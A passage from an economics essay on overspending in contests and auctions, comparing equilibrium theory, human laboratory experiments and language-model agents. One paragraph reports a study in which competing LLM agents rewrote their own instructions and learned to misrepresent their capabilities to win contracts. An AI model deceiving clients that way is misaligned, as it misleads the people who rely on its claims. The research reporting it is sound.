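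In the lottery contest with r = 1, two agents at the Nash equilibrium spend $25 each and earn $25 each. If one of them raises its spending to $30, it wins about 55 percent of the time and earns $24.55, while the other earns $20.45. The extra spending lowers its own earnings by 45 cents and its rival's by $4.55, so a manager who keeps the agent that earned more will keep the one that overspent.

This continues until both agents spend $50. If one then raises its spending to $60, it loses $5.45 on average while its rival loses $4.55. If it instead cuts its spending to $40, it earns $4.44 on average while its rival earns $5.56. Either change leaves that agent behind its rival, so spending $50 each is stable, and together the two spend the full value of the prize.

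Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, solved the general case. When the n contestants make up the whole population and r is at most n/(n − 1), each spends rV/n in the stable outcome, so together they spend rV, however many they are. With a $100 prize and r = 1, two rivals spend $100 in total instead of the $50 of the Nash equilibrium, and ten rivals spend $100 instead of $90. With r = 1.5, two rivals spend $150 in total, so each loses $25 on average.

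Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, gives a simple way to derive the formula. If only relative earnings count, a contestant gains V by winning. If it loses, some rival gains V, which raises the average earnings of its n − 1 rivals by V/(n − 1). The contestants therefore compete as if the prize were worth nV/(n − 1), or $200 for two contestants. Putting this prize into the Nash formula for total spending, r(n − 1)V/n, gives rV.

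Leininger also argues that these outcomes are not really overdissipation, because in nature the winner's prize comes from the losers. If two animals fight over territory they already share, the difference between winning and losing is twice what the winner takes. That makes heavy spending rational for the contestants, but society still loses what they spend, as with Tullock's thieves.

How much agents overspend depends on the size of the pool from which rivals are drawn. Leininger (2008), in *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences in Contests*, considers two-player contests between members of a population of N. With r = 1 and a $100 prize, stable spending is as follows:

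| Agents in the pool | Each spends | Both spend together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50 | $100 |
| 5 | $31.25 | $62.50 |
| 10 | $27.78 | $55.56 |
| 100 | $25.25 | $50.51 |

When a pool has only two agents, every dollar one loses improves the other's relative position. In a pool of a hundred, hurting the current opponent doesn't affect the other 98 agents, which are also competing for survival.

In Leininger's model, selection has the same result whether it acts on spending or on agents' goals. If it acts on goals, the stable agents choose best replies but count a rival's loss as a gain to themselves, with a weight of 1/(N − 1). Better strategic reasoning would not correct their overspending, because it comes from this goal. If selection instead gave agents some concern for each other, they would earn more. *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest* (Milchtaich and Zahojay, 2023) proves that mutual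 altruism can only help the contestants and mutual spite can only harm them.

### Agents chosen by win rate or rank

The scoring rule therefore strongly affects how much AI agents spend. Suppose a developer trains an agent against a copy of itself. Training should push the agent's spending towards $25 if the score is its own profit, but towards $50 if the score is its profit minus the copy's.

A score that counts only wins is worse than either, because it leaves out costs, so only the agent's budget limits its spending. If each of two agents may spend $80, both will end up spending all of it, using up $160 on a $100 prize. A leaderboard that ranks agents by win rate has this flaw unless it also fixes what each agent may spend or subtracts the cost from the score.

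Experiments with language models suggest that competitive selection can change agents in ways nobody asked for, although most of this evidence concerns honesty and tone rather than spending. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), two agents with private capability profiles compete for a client's contract in each of 50 bidding scenarios, reflect on their results, and rewrite their own instructions. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), these agents learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. The agents adapted individually rather than some surviving over others, but winning guides both processes.

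*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) compared ordinary debates between language models with debates in which the prompt stressed competition. The competitive prompt made the models more boastful, inflammatory and aggressive. The most competitive model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also topped LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. This is consistent with rankings rewarding competitiveness, but the study covered only a few models, and the strongest model might have been the best at following a competitive prompt.

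Selection can also reduce spending. In one version of the market in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, the surviving agents used fewer tokens, the units of text that models process and users typically pay for, but also became less accurate. Nobody had told the agents how they would be paid, so the change came from which agents survived. Agents that haven't been selected for beating each other may also compete less than theory predicts. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), where firms choose how much to produce, AI agents facing each other ended up with prices above the competitive level. Spiteful agents would have produced more, pushing prices down.

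### Would owners notice?

One objection is that owners care about profit, not rank, and will retire an agent that wastes their money. Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, makes a version of this argument against the evolutionary theory. In that theory, contestants reach the stable outcome by imitating whoever is most successful, but imitation can leave them with losses they could avoid by not competing. With r = 1.5, an owner who loses an average of $25 per contest has good reason to stop.

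With r = 1 the case is less clear, because the owner breaks even. Suppose both agents spend $50 and one owner cuts its agent's spending to the most profitable level, about $21. That owner's average earnings rise from zero to $8.58, but the rival's rise to $20.71. The owner will be pleased if it looks at profit, but if it compares its agent with the rival, it will think the agent has become worse and may reverse the cut.

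Luck makes the improvement hard to see. The owner sees the lower spending immediately, but has to learn from experience how many more contests the agent loses as a result. With a prize of $100 that an agent either wins or doesn't, it would take about 250 contests at each level of spending before a difference of $8.58 stood out clearly from chance. A firm that bids for advertising space thousands of times a day can learn this quickly, but a firm that competes for two large contracts a year can't.

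Someone other than the owners may also be selecting the agents. A developer that tunes an agent to climb a leaderboard sees the agent's rank but not customers' profits, and customers with no better information may buy by rank. Even firms that pursue profit can lose out to spiteful ones when there are few competitors. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm with market power can reduce its own chance of survival and still be more likely to survive than its rivals, if its actions harm them more.

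If selection by rank drives spending, agents selected from a pool of two should spend about twice as much as agents selected from a pool of a hundred in the same contest. If owners select for profit, pool size should make no difference. A developer could test this cheaply with simulated contests, as long as it recorded what each agent spent as well as which one won.

Records of which agents firms replace would also help, particularly where selecting by profit and selecting by rank would give different results. In Leininger's 2008 paper, an agent that maximises its lead over its rival meets one that maximises profit. The first spends $44 and earns $22, and the second spends $22 and earns $11. The first earns twice as much as its rival, but a profit-maximiser in its place would have earned its owner $25. If firms usually keep such agents, selection by rank is the better explanation, and if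 they usually replace them, the objection about owners is right.

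## People in laboratory contests

The formulas for the lottery contest assume that every rival chooses its best reply, but people usually spend more than the formulas predict. Economists have measured the difference by paying volunteers, mostly students, to compete for small prizes. If people overspend because they reason badly, AI agents that reason better could waste less, which is the main argument that capability reduces waste.

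### The all-pay auction as a benchmark

Many of these experiments use the all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins for certain and every bidder pays. Suppose two bidders compete for $100. No pair of fixed bids is an equilibrium, so each bidder has to be unpredictable. If one bids $40, the other will bid $41, and the first would then do better to bid $42 or nothing. If one bids $100, the other prefers to bid zero, and the first could then win with $1.

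Let F(b) be the chance that the rival bids less than b. With a prize of V, a bid of b earns F(b)V − b on average. A bidder is willing to choose at random only among bids that earn the same average. The lowest of these bids must be close to zero, because a bid that almost always loses is not worth paying for. Such a bid earns nothing, so all the others must earn nothing too:

F(b)V − b = 0, which gives F(b) = b/V.

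This means each bidder spreads its bids evenly between 0 and V. With a $100 prize, a bid of $30 wins 30 percent of the time, so it returns $30 on average. On average, each bidder bids $50, so together they spend $100 and neither makes a profit. In any single round, they have an even chance of spending more than $100 between them.

With n bidders, a bid has to beat n − 1 rivals. If all the bidders follow the same strategy, F(b) is the (n − 1)th root of b/V. Each bids V/n on average, so total spending still averages V. Twelve bidders competing for $100 would bid $8.33 each on average, and about three-quarters of their bids would be $5 or less.

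### All-pay auctions with people

In *All-pay auctions*, Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006) tested this with 120 economics students in groups of 4, 8 or 12. Each group played ten rounds for a prize of 100 points and saw all the bids after every round. The bids added up to more than the prize in over nine rounds out of ten, and to at least two to three times the prize in most rounds. A few students bid more than 100 points. Only 4 of the 120 finished with a profit, although anyone could have avoided a loss by always bidding zero.

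| Bidders in the group | Average total bid, first round | Average total bid, last round |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250 | 210 |
| 8 | 430 | 270 |
| 12 | 490 | 240 |

Larger groups spent much more at first, but by the last round group size made no clear difference. With experience, people mostly learned to stay out. In groups of 12, the share of students who bid five points or less rose from about a third in the first round to about 70 percent by the fifth. The students who kept competing bid as much as before. On average, three or four students stayed active in each group, regardless of its size, and their bids alone added up to twice the prize.

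Not everyone bids too much. *Highly Competitive Contests* (Rentschler and Turocy, 2015) describes earlier experiments in which bidders knew only their own value for the prize. Those with low values often bid less than the equilibrium, sometimes nothing, while those with high values bid more. Overbidding is also less reliable with only two bidders, where neither Potters and colleagues (1998) nor Ernst and Thöni (2013) clearly found it.

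Rentschler and Turocy's own experiment did find overbidding with two bidders. The prize was worth either 15 or 30 to each bidder, and the same pairs met for 40 rounds. When the two values were unrelated, a pair spent about 26 per round in the second half of the experiment, compared with 19 in equilibrium. When the values usually matched, a bidder with a high value could expect the rival to have one too. Pairs spent about 32, compared with 23 in equilibrium, and the bidders with high values lost money on average.

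In these versions, bids moved towards the equilibrium with practice. In others, the prize was worth the same to both bidders, but each had only an imperfect clue to its value. In those versions, bids tended to move away from the equilibrium, so practice does not always correct mistakes when bidders can't easily tell a bad bid from bad luck.

### Lottery contests with people

Overbidding is better documented in the lottery contest. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 experiments and found statistically significant overbidding in 28. The median excess over the equilibrium was 72 percent, and the excess ranged from 10 to 256 percent among the 28. With a $100 prize, an excess of 72 percent means that two players spend $86 in total instead of $50. Four players spend $129 instead of $75, so they lose money as a group.

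A broader survey by Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2014), *A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments*, also covers tournaments in which the best performance wins but luck affects performance. Average effort in these tournaments is usually close to the theoretical prediction.

People's bids in lottery contests vary widely, although in theory identical players should all bid the same amount. Sheremeta (2016), in *Impulsive Behavior in Competition*, had 184 students bid once for a prize of $8 against an opponent they could not identify. The equilibrium bid was $2, as in Millner and Pratt's experiment. The students bid from nothing to $10, and 79 percent bid more than $2. The average bid was $3.62, which left them with an average gain of 38 cents instead of the $2 they would have averaged at equilibrium. In experiments with many rounds, each person's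 bids also vary between rounds, and people tend to bid more after a win, even though the last draw has no effect on the next one.

Theory better predicts how people respond to changes in a contest. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that people spend more when the prize is larger and less when luck matters more, as predicted. They also usually spend less when the rivals are unequal, although the elimination contests in the previous section were an exception.

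Overbidding can also depend on the details of a contest, even when the equilibrium stays the same. Kovenock, Song and Trevisan (2026), in *Identity-dependent externalities can mitigate overbidding in Tullock contests*, compared two kinds of three-player lottery contest at Chapman University. In one kind, the losers' payoffs depended on who won, as when a firm would rather lose a contract to a distant competitor than to a close one. The other kind was a standard contest with the same equilibrium bids, so an agent that calculated the equilibrium would bid the same in both. People overbid in the standard contest, but in the first kind their total bids were not statistically different from the equilibrium. The difference came from the two players with the most at stake, since the third overbid in both.

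### The dollar auction

In the dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971, an auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their own bid. Suppose bids rise in steps of 5 cents, and one bidder has reached 95 cents when the other bids $1. The first bidder loses 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents by winning with $1.05. The other bidder would then lose a whole dollar by stopping, so they have the same reason to continue. Bids can therefore go far beyond the value of the prize.

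People often continue with something because of *sunk costs*, meaning large sums they have already spent and cannot recover. But continuing can also be sensible. A bidder who is behind must add 10 cents to take the lead, and wins a dollar if the rival then gives up. If the chance of that is more than one in ten, raising the bid makes money on average, whether the bidding has reached 20 cents or $5.

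A good reasoner would ignore what it had already spent, but that would not always keep the bidding low. In one equilibrium, both bidders give up at random and together pay about a dollar on average. In another, one bidder always raises and the other gives up immediately, so the auction ends at 5 cents. Both bidders could understand this perfectly and still disagree about which of them should give up.

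Sunk costs can't explain why the 184 students overbid in the lottery contest, since they bid only once and had spent nothing beforehand.

### Mistakes and impulsive bids

Sheremeta tested several explanations on these students in an eight-part experiment. Misjudging their rivals does not fully explain their high bids, because 91 percent bid more than the best reply to their own guess of what their opponent had bid. If the rival bids y, the best reply is √(8y) − y, which is never more than $2. Someone who expects a bid of $5 should bid only $1.32. The students tended to match high bids when they should have bid less.

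Many people may go with the first number that seems reasonable. Sheremeta gave a $100 version of the problem to professors at several universities, and a very common answer was $50, twice the equilibrium bid. The students took a Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. Those who got all three right bid $2.56 on average, and those who got none right bid $4.38. Scores on an ordinary mathematics test predicted bids less well. Checking a first idea seems to matter more than skill at calculation.

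If two people from the most reflective group competed for the $8 prize, they would together spend $5.12 on average. Two from the least reflective group would spend $8.76, which is more than the prize. This comparison is between different people, so it doesn't prove that improving someone's reasoning would lower that person's bids. An experiment by Sheremeta and Zhang comes closer to a direct test. Pairs who made decisions together bid 25 percent less than individuals, perhaps because each could catch the other's mistakes.

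Reflection does not help in every contest. *Contests with money and time* reports on all-pay auctions for money and auctions in which people bid their own time, where the losers had to stay in the laboratory for as long as they had bid. It found average losses in both, but people with higher reflection scores made better decisions only when they were bidding money.

Mistakes also cost little and are hard to notice. In a four-player lottery contest for $100, a player who bids twice the equilibrium amount earns $2.50 on average instead of $6.25. A player who sees only wins and losses can easily miss the difference. Overbidding falls when experimenters divide the prize in proportion to the bids instead of drawing a winner. An agent that can calculate its average earnings would not need the prize to be divided this way to notice the difference.

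Predicting rivals a few steps ahead is a different skill, and more of it could raise spending. Rasooly (2022), in *Going... going... wrong*, ran all-pay auctions in which each of two bidders had a random value for the prize. A bidder who expects the rival to bid at random should bid zero. One who expects zero should bid 1, and one who expects 1 should usually bid 2. Each step raises the bid, but after only a few steps it is still tiny. The Oxford students in the experiment bid 45 percent of the prize's value on average, compared with about a third in equilibrium. When asked to explain their bids, they almost never mentioned this kind of reasoning.

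### The size of the budget

Experimenters usually give people money to bid with, and people bid more when they are given more. In an earlier experiment by Sheremeta, four players competed for a prize of 120, for which the equilibrium bid was 22.5. Players with a budget of 60 bid 29.3 on average, while those with a budget of 40 bid 21.0. Both budgets were large enough for the equilibrium bid. But someone choosing at random would bid 30 on average with the larger budget and 20 with the smaller one, so confused players would overbid on average only with the larger budget.

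This may explain the two experiments in Sheremeta's survey that found no significant overbidding. In one of them, players could bid at most 20 for a prize of 72. Across all 30 experiments, overbidding increased with the budget relative to the prize. A later comment with the same main title, *Overbidding And Heterogeneous Behavior In Contest Experiments*, analysed the same data with a different statistical model. Its results are also consistent with overbidding first rising with the budget and then falling.

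People may also be careless with money that feels like a gift. Price and Sheremeta found that people bid less when they had earned their budget, and also when they received it in small amounts instead of all at once. A good reasoner would bid the same in each case and leave any money it didn't need unspent. For an agent that still makes mistakes, a tight budget is a simple safeguard against overbidding, even if it is large enough for the equilibrium bid.

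### Wanting to win

Some people may overbid because they enjoy winning. To test this, Sheremeta had the 184 students bid in a contest with a prize of $0. They had to pay their bids and could gain only the news that they had won, but 47 percent of them bid something. Those who bid more for the $0 prize also tended to bid more for the $8 prize.

If winning feels as good as an extra w dollars, a two-player contest for V has an equilibrium bid of (V + w)/4. To explain the average bid of $3.62 by enjoyment alone, winning would have to feel worth $6.48 on top of the $8, which seems like a lot. Some of the bids for a prize worth nothing were probably mistakes, since students who had misunderstood the rules made larger ones. Others may have bid because they thought the experimenter expected them to.

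Better reasoning would not stop people from enjoying winning, and those who enjoy it get something for their money. But when an agent competes for a principal, the principal may get little pleasure from the agent's victories, so delegating to an agent that doesn't enjoy winning would save money.

People may also care about doing better than their rivals. The students chose between $3 for each of two people and various unequal splits. Those who more often accepted a smaller total to get ahead, or to avoid falling behind, also bid more in the contest. If a player values each dollar the rival loses at r dollars, the equilibrium bid is (1 + r)V/4. To explain the average bid, r would have to be about 0.81, meaning that players would value a dollar lost by the rival almost as much as a dollar gained themselves.

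Better reasoning would not remove this goal, just as it would not for agents selected by rank. But the goal may matter less for people than it first appears. After Sheremeta accounted for reflection scores, neither competitiveness nor bidding for a prize worth nothing clearly predicted how much a student would bid for the $8.

### Biases that hold spending down

People also misjudge probabilities, which can raise or lower their bids. They often treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. According to calculations in Sheremeta's survey, a typical bias would lower each bid in a two-player contest for $100 from $25 to about $13. With 15 players, each has only a small chance of winning, and the same bias would raise bids from about $6 to $7.

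In the eight-part experiment, students who made inconsistent choices in two well-known tests of decisions under uncertainty did not bid significantly more than the others. Misjudged probabilities therefore can't be the main reason people overbid in two-player contests. A better reasoner would not misjudge probabilities in this way, but correcting the error would raise spending in a two-player contest.

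Dislike of losses has a similar effect. Nearly all of the students in the eight-part experiment were loss-averse, meaning that a loss mattered more to them than a gain of the same size. Those who were more loss-averse tended to bid less, although even the most cautious overbid on average. In theory, two players competing for $100 bid $20 each if losses count twice as much as gains. Agents that care only about average profit would bid $25 each. Replacing people with such agents removes some habits that waste money and others that save it, but the wasteful habits have the larger effect in most experiments.

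### How much better reasoning can save

Suppose one of the 184 students is replaced by an agent that maximises its own profit, and its rival always bids the average of $3.62. The agent bids $1.76 and earns 86 cents on average instead of 38. Total spending falls from $7.24 to $5.38. The rival gains even more than the agent's owner, because it now wins about two times in three. If both players are replaced, each bids $2 and total spending falls to $4, which is 45 percent less than the original $7.24 but still half of the prize.

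The amount that could be saved depends on the contest. The figures below are for a prize of $100. The lottery contest figures use overbidding rates that Lim and colleagues measured, as reported in Sheremeta's survey. The all-pay auction figures are from the last round of Gneezy and Smorodinsky's experiment.

| Contest | People spend | Spending in equilibrium | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery contest, 2 players | $65 | $50 | $15 |
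| Lottery contest, 4 players | $121 | $75 | $46 |
| Lottery contest, 9 players | $293 | $89 | $204 |
| All-pay auction, 4 bidders | $210 | $100 | $110 |
| All-pay auction, 12 bidders | $240 | $100 | $140 |

Better reasoning reduces waste the most in large contests, but large contests also have the most waste left. Nine people in a lottery contest together lose $193, while nine agents at the equilibrium together gain $11. The agents still spend 89 percent of the prize's value on competing.

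Some of the saving could also disappear if it attracts new contestants. Agents that can expect a small profit have less reason to stay away than people who expect to lose $21 each. In a two-player contest, one extra agent would cancel the saving, because three agents spend $67 in equilibrium, slightly more than two people do.

Rivals in laboratory contests sometimes manage to spend less than the equilibrium amount. When Cason and colleagues let two contestants talk, the contestants usually agreed on bids close to zero. Kimbrough and colleagues offered rivals a coin flip instead of a contest, and the rivals often accepted it, even when the result was not binding. If two equal rivals are competing for $100, a coin flip that both respect saves the $50 they would otherwise spend in equilibrium.

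## Language models in auctions and contests

If AI agents reason better than students in a laboratory, they should bid closer to the equilibrium and waste less. There is little direct evidence on whether they do. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games. None of them used a lottery contest or an all-pay auction. Other experiments from 2026 are similar, but each lacks a human comparison, a language model, or the freedom to spend too much.

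Teo attributes people's errors to their inability to do all the calculations that a game requires. Language models are trained on text that includes the solutions to well-known games, so Teo predicts that they can reproduce those solutions without the human errors. A model playing a two-player lottery contest for $100 should therefore bid about $25, while the people in Lim and colleagues' experiment bid about $32. In an unfamiliar contest, the model has no solution from training to reproduce, and Teo expects it to make errors of its own.

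### Twenty-five models, including an all-pay auction

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) has the broadest data, covering 826,990 decisions by 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. The newest models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their developers have since replaced. Four of the games were competitive: an all-pay auction, two auctions in which only the winner pays, and Colonel Blotto, in which players divide a fixed force among several battlefields.

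The models behaved similarly in these four games, scoring between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index of competitiveness. Models that cost 30 times as much to run showed no detectable advantage in strategic competence. If the same were true in real contests, a firm would gain little by buying a more expensive agent.

But similar bids can all be too high. Affonso names some games in which the models came close to the theoretical answer, but not the all-pay auction, and the paper does not report the all-pay bids separately. The public dataset should show whether the models overbid, because Affonso calculated each bid as a share of the bidder's value. Two bidders who value a prize equally should each bid half its value on average, so a higher average would mean overbidding.

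Cooperation varied far more, from 1.5 percent of choices for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures come from ten games, including several versions of the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The upgrade game with a $15 fee has the same structure, since the two firms earn $25 each if neither buys the agent and $10 each if both do. Agents that cooperate could therefore save the firms money that agents accurately choosing their best replies would spend.

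Newer models are not consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. Cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash among Google's. Some cooperation also depended on whether more rounds were to come. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games until the ninth round of ten and never in the last, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. A contest for a single contract resembles a last round, so an agent like Gemini 3 Pro might show no restraint in such a contest.

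The most capable models played each combination of game and opponent only once, and only against simple programs with fixed strategies, while the cheaper models also played each other. This difference in opponents may explain part of the gap in cooperation, but probably not most of it, because right after an opponent cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time and GPT-5 Nano only 2 percent.

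### Auctions and the winner's curse

The evidence is better for auctions in which only the winner pays. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best to bid exactly what the item is worth to them, because bidding less could lose them a good deal and bidding more could make them overpay.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so it profits only if it bids less than the item is worth to it. Suppose three bidders each have a value drawn uniformly from the same range starting at zero. If two of them bid a fixed fraction of their values, the third's chance of beating both is proportional to the square of its own bid, b. If its value is v, its expected profit is proportional to (v − b)b², which is greatest when b is two-thirds of v.

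In these examples, the bidders know what the item is worth to them. An oil field is worth roughly the same to every company, but nobody knows its exact value, so each company has to estimate it. The company with the highest estimate usually wins, and the highest estimate is usually too high. Winners who overlook this pay too much, which economists call the *winner's curse*.

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested both kinds of auction with three bidders. In the common-value auctions, the item was worth between 20 and 29, and each bidder saw that value plus a random error of up to 20 in either direction. The largest of three such errors averages +10, so if all three bid what they see, the winner of a first-price auction overpays by 10 on average. The winner of a second-price auction pays the middle estimate, whose error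 averages zero, and so breaks even on average. More bidders make the winner's curse worse, because the largest error grows with the number of bidders, averaging about +16 with ten.

A revision of the paper from September 2026 covers five models released in 2024 and 2025. The table gives the average distance between their bids and the theoretical benchmark, as a percentage of the average benchmark bid:

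| Bidders | First-price, private values | Second-price, private values | First-price, common value | Second-price, common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 6 | 48 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 28 | 9 | 60 | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24 | 10 | 54 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 3 | 60 | 31 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1 | 0.2 | 30 | 15 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38 | 55 | 54 | 32 |

The human figures are rough because Shah and colleagues reconstructed them from summaries in older papers. The common-value columns use a different, profit-based benchmark and are best compared only with each other.

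GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly right when values were private. In first-price auctions, when GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash erred, they usually bid too high, as people do. In second-price auctions, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly bid too low, whereas people still tend to bid too high. Llama-3-8B, a small model, usually bid too low in both types of auction.

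All five models, including GPT-5-mini, showed the winner's curse, and it was stronger in first-price auctions. The evidence for GPT-5-mini is only 30 bids in each format. Being able to bid correctly for an item of known value did not prevent overbidding when the bidder also had to work out what winning would reveal about the item's value. Many contests are for prizes of uncertain value, such as a patent or a radio licence. Overbidding is also more harmful in these contests than in an ordinary auction, where it only transfers money to the seller.

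Auction rules can prevent some mistakes. In one version of the second-price auction, the price rises in steps, and bidders decide at each step only whether to stay in. GPT-4o's average error fell from 11 percent with sealed bids to about 1 percent in this version. GPT-5-mini never completed it. It described the best strategy instead of going through the steps, so it placed no bids.

Bid timing also depended on the rules. In 19 of 30 auctions modelled on eBay with a fixed closing time, the winner placed the decisive bid in the last period. When late bids extended the auction, this happened in 2 of 30.

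Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated well-known experiments with double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both make offers. Markets of language models approached the equilibrium more slowly than markets of people, or never reached it, and allocated goods less efficiently. This inefficiency came from poor trades, not from effort spent on beating rivals.

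### A contest with a fixed budget

In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran a Colonel Blotto tournament for people and language models. Each contestant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever made more trips to a state won it, and whoever won more states won the match. People submitted their entries by early November 2025. The final tournament included 207 of these and 207 entries from 26 models, and every entry played every other once.

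People took all of the top ten places. Their entries won an average of 4.63 states per match, compared with 4.37 for the models. The models' entries were more predictable. About 27 percent of them divided the trips almost equally, while only 7 percent of the human entries did. A rival can easily beat an equal division by giving up one state and sending an extra trip to each of the others. The best human entries concentrated on about five states but still sent a few trips to the rest, which was enough to win those states when rivals had abandoned them.

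The averages conceal a large difference between models. A win counted as one point and a tie as half, so the published scores imply the following:

| Entries | Average points out of 413 |
|---|---|
| Best human entry | 357 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 294 |
| Grok 4 | 291 |
| GPT-5 | 277 |
| All human entries | 238 |
| All model entries | 175 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 |

The strongest models tested therefore beat the average person but not the best people, and stronger models have come out since. The spread also suggests that Affonso's narrow index of competitiveness misses differences in skill, because two models can commit similar amounts and still differ greatly in how often they win.

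The budget in this game is fixed and unused trips are worth nothing, so a better strategy changes who wins but not how much is spent in total. Likewise, if firms compete with fixed campaign budgets, more skilful agents might change which firms win without adding to the waste. The surplus would change only if the new winner made better use of the prize, or if firms raised their budgets.

### Agents that pay for their own reasoning

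An agent can also waste money by thinking too long, since its principal pays for the tokens it generates. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) gave five small models a stock of energy and deducted some for every token. The agents earned energy by answering quiz questions correctly, with rewards of 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty. An agent that ran out was switched off unless another agent donated some energy. The simulation was partly a contest, because agents that solved the same question split the reward, but each still used the full amount of energy for its own reasoning.

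The cost of generating T tokens with a model of S billion parameters was

0.015 × T × √S.

If a correct answer is worth 500 units, a model with 4 billion parameters can use about 16,700 tokens before it makes a loss, and a model with 9 billion can use about 11,100. If two agents answer the same question, each can use only half as many.

The two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, used the most energy and spent more than they earned. Among agents told to maximise their own energy and charged the normal prices, the three smaller models stayed active for all 30 rounds in every run. The larger models still spent more than they earned when Hansen and colleagues charged every model the same price per token, so their higher normal price was not the only reason for their losses.

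This is only weak evidence that capability leads to overspending in contests. Both larger models come from the Qwen family, all five are much smaller than leading models, and most of the spending went on answering questions rather than beating rivals. It does show that a more capable model can be a worse choice if its computing costs more than the reward is worth. Comparisons of agents in a contest should therefore count the cost of reasoning as well as the bids.

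The agents rarely chose to sabotage each other when Hansen and colleagues let them do so at little loss to themselves. When told to maximise the group's total energy, some gave energy away to revive others and ran out themselves. A principal's instructions may therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

Instructions can also increase waste. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), competitive prompts made models more boastful and aggressive. Hansen and colleagues note that competitive pressure also made those models worse at the task they were debating. The extra rivalry added effort and reduced the value of the work.

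### People bidding against machines

For some time, many contests will probably pit people against agents. People may compete differently against an agent because it plays differently than a person would, or because they know it is an agent.

Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, separated these two effects in a live all-pay auction with 1,395 people in February and March 2026. Two players competed for 100 points by raising their bids in steps of 5, and both paid their final bids. Each pair played 30 rounds. The artificial opponents were small neural networks trained on human play, not language models. One imitated typical bidding, and the other gave more weight to decisions that had turned out well.

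The instructions described the opponent in different ways but never falsely. Some people read that they faced a human, some that they faced an AI trained to play optimally, and some that it could be either of two types. Others learned nothing about the opponent. For the same actual opponent, descriptions changed the typical winning bid as follows:

- Mentioning a possible human raised it by 6.7 points.
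- Mentioning a possible AI trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8 points.
- Mentioning "an AI", or an AI trained to imitate humans, had no detectable effect.

The descriptions mainly affected how often people raised their own bids while already ahead, even though most people ended up believing they had faced a machine, including 61 percent of those told for certain that they faced a human.

A firm with a strong agent might therefore save money by advertising the agent's strength, because it can win with a lower bid if rivals give up sooner. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system but leaves the wording open, so firms could choose the description that suits them. Advertising might become less effective, though, once every firm claimed that its agent played optimally.

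Facing an actual agent lowered the typical winning bid by about 9 points. But it also made it less common for both players to profit, which happened in 5 percent of pairs with an agent, compared with 15 percent of human pairs. Some human pairs had reached an unspoken truce and took turns winning with low bids. The agents had few such truces to learn from, because both players had profited in only 28 of the 206 pairs whose play trained them. Agents trained on ordinary human play could therefore fail to learn this valuable behavior.

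These results don't directly measure how much of the prize each pair used up, because the winning bid leaves out what the loser paid, which could be any amount up to 5 points below the winning bid. People may also have taken more risks than they would with their own money, because a negative balance only cost them their bonus. The agents never gave up when they were one step behind, so the only way to beat them was to raise again while ahead. People might bid quite differently against other agents.

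People seem to expect language models to reason well. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, paid people to play a beauty contest, in which the winner is whoever picks the number closest to a set fraction of the average. Each further step of reasoning leads to a lower number, and the equilibrium is zero. The same people picked lower numbers against language models than against other people.

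In a lottery contest, expectations about a rival's bid should hardly matter to someone who bids to maximize their expected profit. With a $100 prize, the best bid is about $22 against a rival who bids $45, and $25 against a rival who bids the equilibrium $25. But the students in Sheremeta's experiment tended to match high bids. People who do this might bid much less against an agent they expect to bid $25 than against a rival they expect to bid $45.

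### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a simple test in which increasingly capable models play the same contest and each model's spending is compared with the equilibrium. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) could serve as a template. Teo tested six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, so that differences between developers would not obscure the effect of size. In a beauty contest and a game about contributing to a shared fund, a model's size determined how many steps of reasoning it used, but the models did not revise their beliefs from round to round as people do. Shah and colleagues likewise found no meaningful learning when models repeated an auction. If the same is true in contests, a model that starts by overbidding will probably continue, whereas many people in all-pay auctions learn to stay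 out.

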